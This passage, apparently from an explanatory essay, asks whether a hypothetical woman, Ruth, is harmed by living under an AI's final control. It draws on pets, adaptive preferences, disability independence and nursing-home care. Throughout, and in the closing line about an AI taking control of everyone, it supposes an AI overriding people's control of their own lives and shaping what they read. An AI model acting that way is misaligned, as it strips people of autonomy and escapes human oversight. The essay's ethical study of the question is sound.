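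A dog can be frustrated when its owner pulls it away from a smell, and it seems to enjoy earning a reward. Owners can give animals more control over such things. Jones describes assistance dogs that open doors with devices designed for dogs, and parrots that start video calls with other parrots. But a dog cannot plan a career or wonder whether it should have moved to another city, so it loses less than Ruth does when somebody else makes the decisions.

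A dog may also lose the experience of mating and raising puppies, but it never had the chance to decide whether to have a family. A working dog may miss its work, though it probably does not care whether the work is useful. Dogs' wild ancestors grew up and looked after themselves, so in one sense dogs have lost an adulthood too. But most dogs would be in danger in a city full of traffic if their owners stopped looking after them, whereas Ruth could manage most of her own affairs tomorrow.

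### Contentment with narrow choices

Even if Ruth says that she is perfectly happy and wants nothing to change, her options may have shaped what she wants. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they must be sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form when they have few options and come to want only what they can have.

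The economist Amartya Sen found a related effect in a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen thought the widows reported so little illness because they had learned to expect very little, not because they were so much healthier.

The encyclopedia gives the example of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave the monastery to work as a cook or a gardener, but he has no idea what those lives are like, so he stays. His choice is weak evidence that the monastery is best for him. Some philosophers therefore say that what matters is what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Ruth could read about free societies, but she has never lived in one, and the AI could have chosen her books.

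Better information might not solve the problem either. On this theory, something benefits people only if they actually want it. An AI could raise people who never wished to run their own lives, and independence would then not benefit them, even if they would have wanted it had they known more. Objective list theories avoid this result because they hold that a lack of independence is a loss whether or not anyone feels it.

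Dismissing what people say about their own lives is dangerous, though. If we treat Ruth's complaints as evidence that her life is bad, and her contentment as evidence that the AI has warped her judgement, nothing she says can count in favour of her life. Outsiders can also misjudge other people's lives. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) found that 54% of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed rated their quality of life as good or excellent, though most outsiders would have expected it to be poor. Some of those interviewed had no doubt adapted to their circumstances, but adapting can also mean discovering good things in a life that other people cannot see.

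Ruth's contentment would be more convincing if she had tried living without the AI's help, could talk to people who had chosen differently, and could leave if she changed her mind. Because she can't leave, her contentment is weaker evidence than a free woman's would be, but it is still evidence. Even if she is missing something important, it does not follow that anyone may force it on her. According to the encyclopedia, a theory of what is good for people does not settle how anyone may treat them.

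### Better than death, and better than many lives

On all three theories of well-being, a happy pet is better off than a dead human. Ruth enjoys most of her days, gets much of what she wants, and has friends and a loving marriage. Her life clearly has worth, even though someone else has the final say.

Many adults depend on other people every day and live well, including some who need help to get out of bed, wash and eat. Disability campaigners have argued since the 1970s that independence means deciding what help you get, who gives it and when, rather than doing everything yourself. A woman who employs an assistant to dress her can choose her clothes and replace an assistant who ignores her. She may need much more help than Ruth and still have more control over her life.

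Nursing homes can also give residents more say in their own care without making them less dependent on the staff. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* (2026) describes homes that let residents decide when to get up and have breakfast, and others that became more like ordinary homes and then had fewer harmful health events.

People who live well while depending on others are therefore good evidence that Ruth's need for care does not ruin her life. They are weaker evidence that the AI's final control does no harm, because many of them have worked hard to limit other people's control over them.

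Ruth's life may still be better than many people's lives today. A mother who cannot feed her children has little control over her life either, and she would have good reason to change places with Ruth. Someone who is already healthy, prosperous and free has much less to gain and more to lose. If an AI took control of everyone, it would make that exchange on behalf of both of them.
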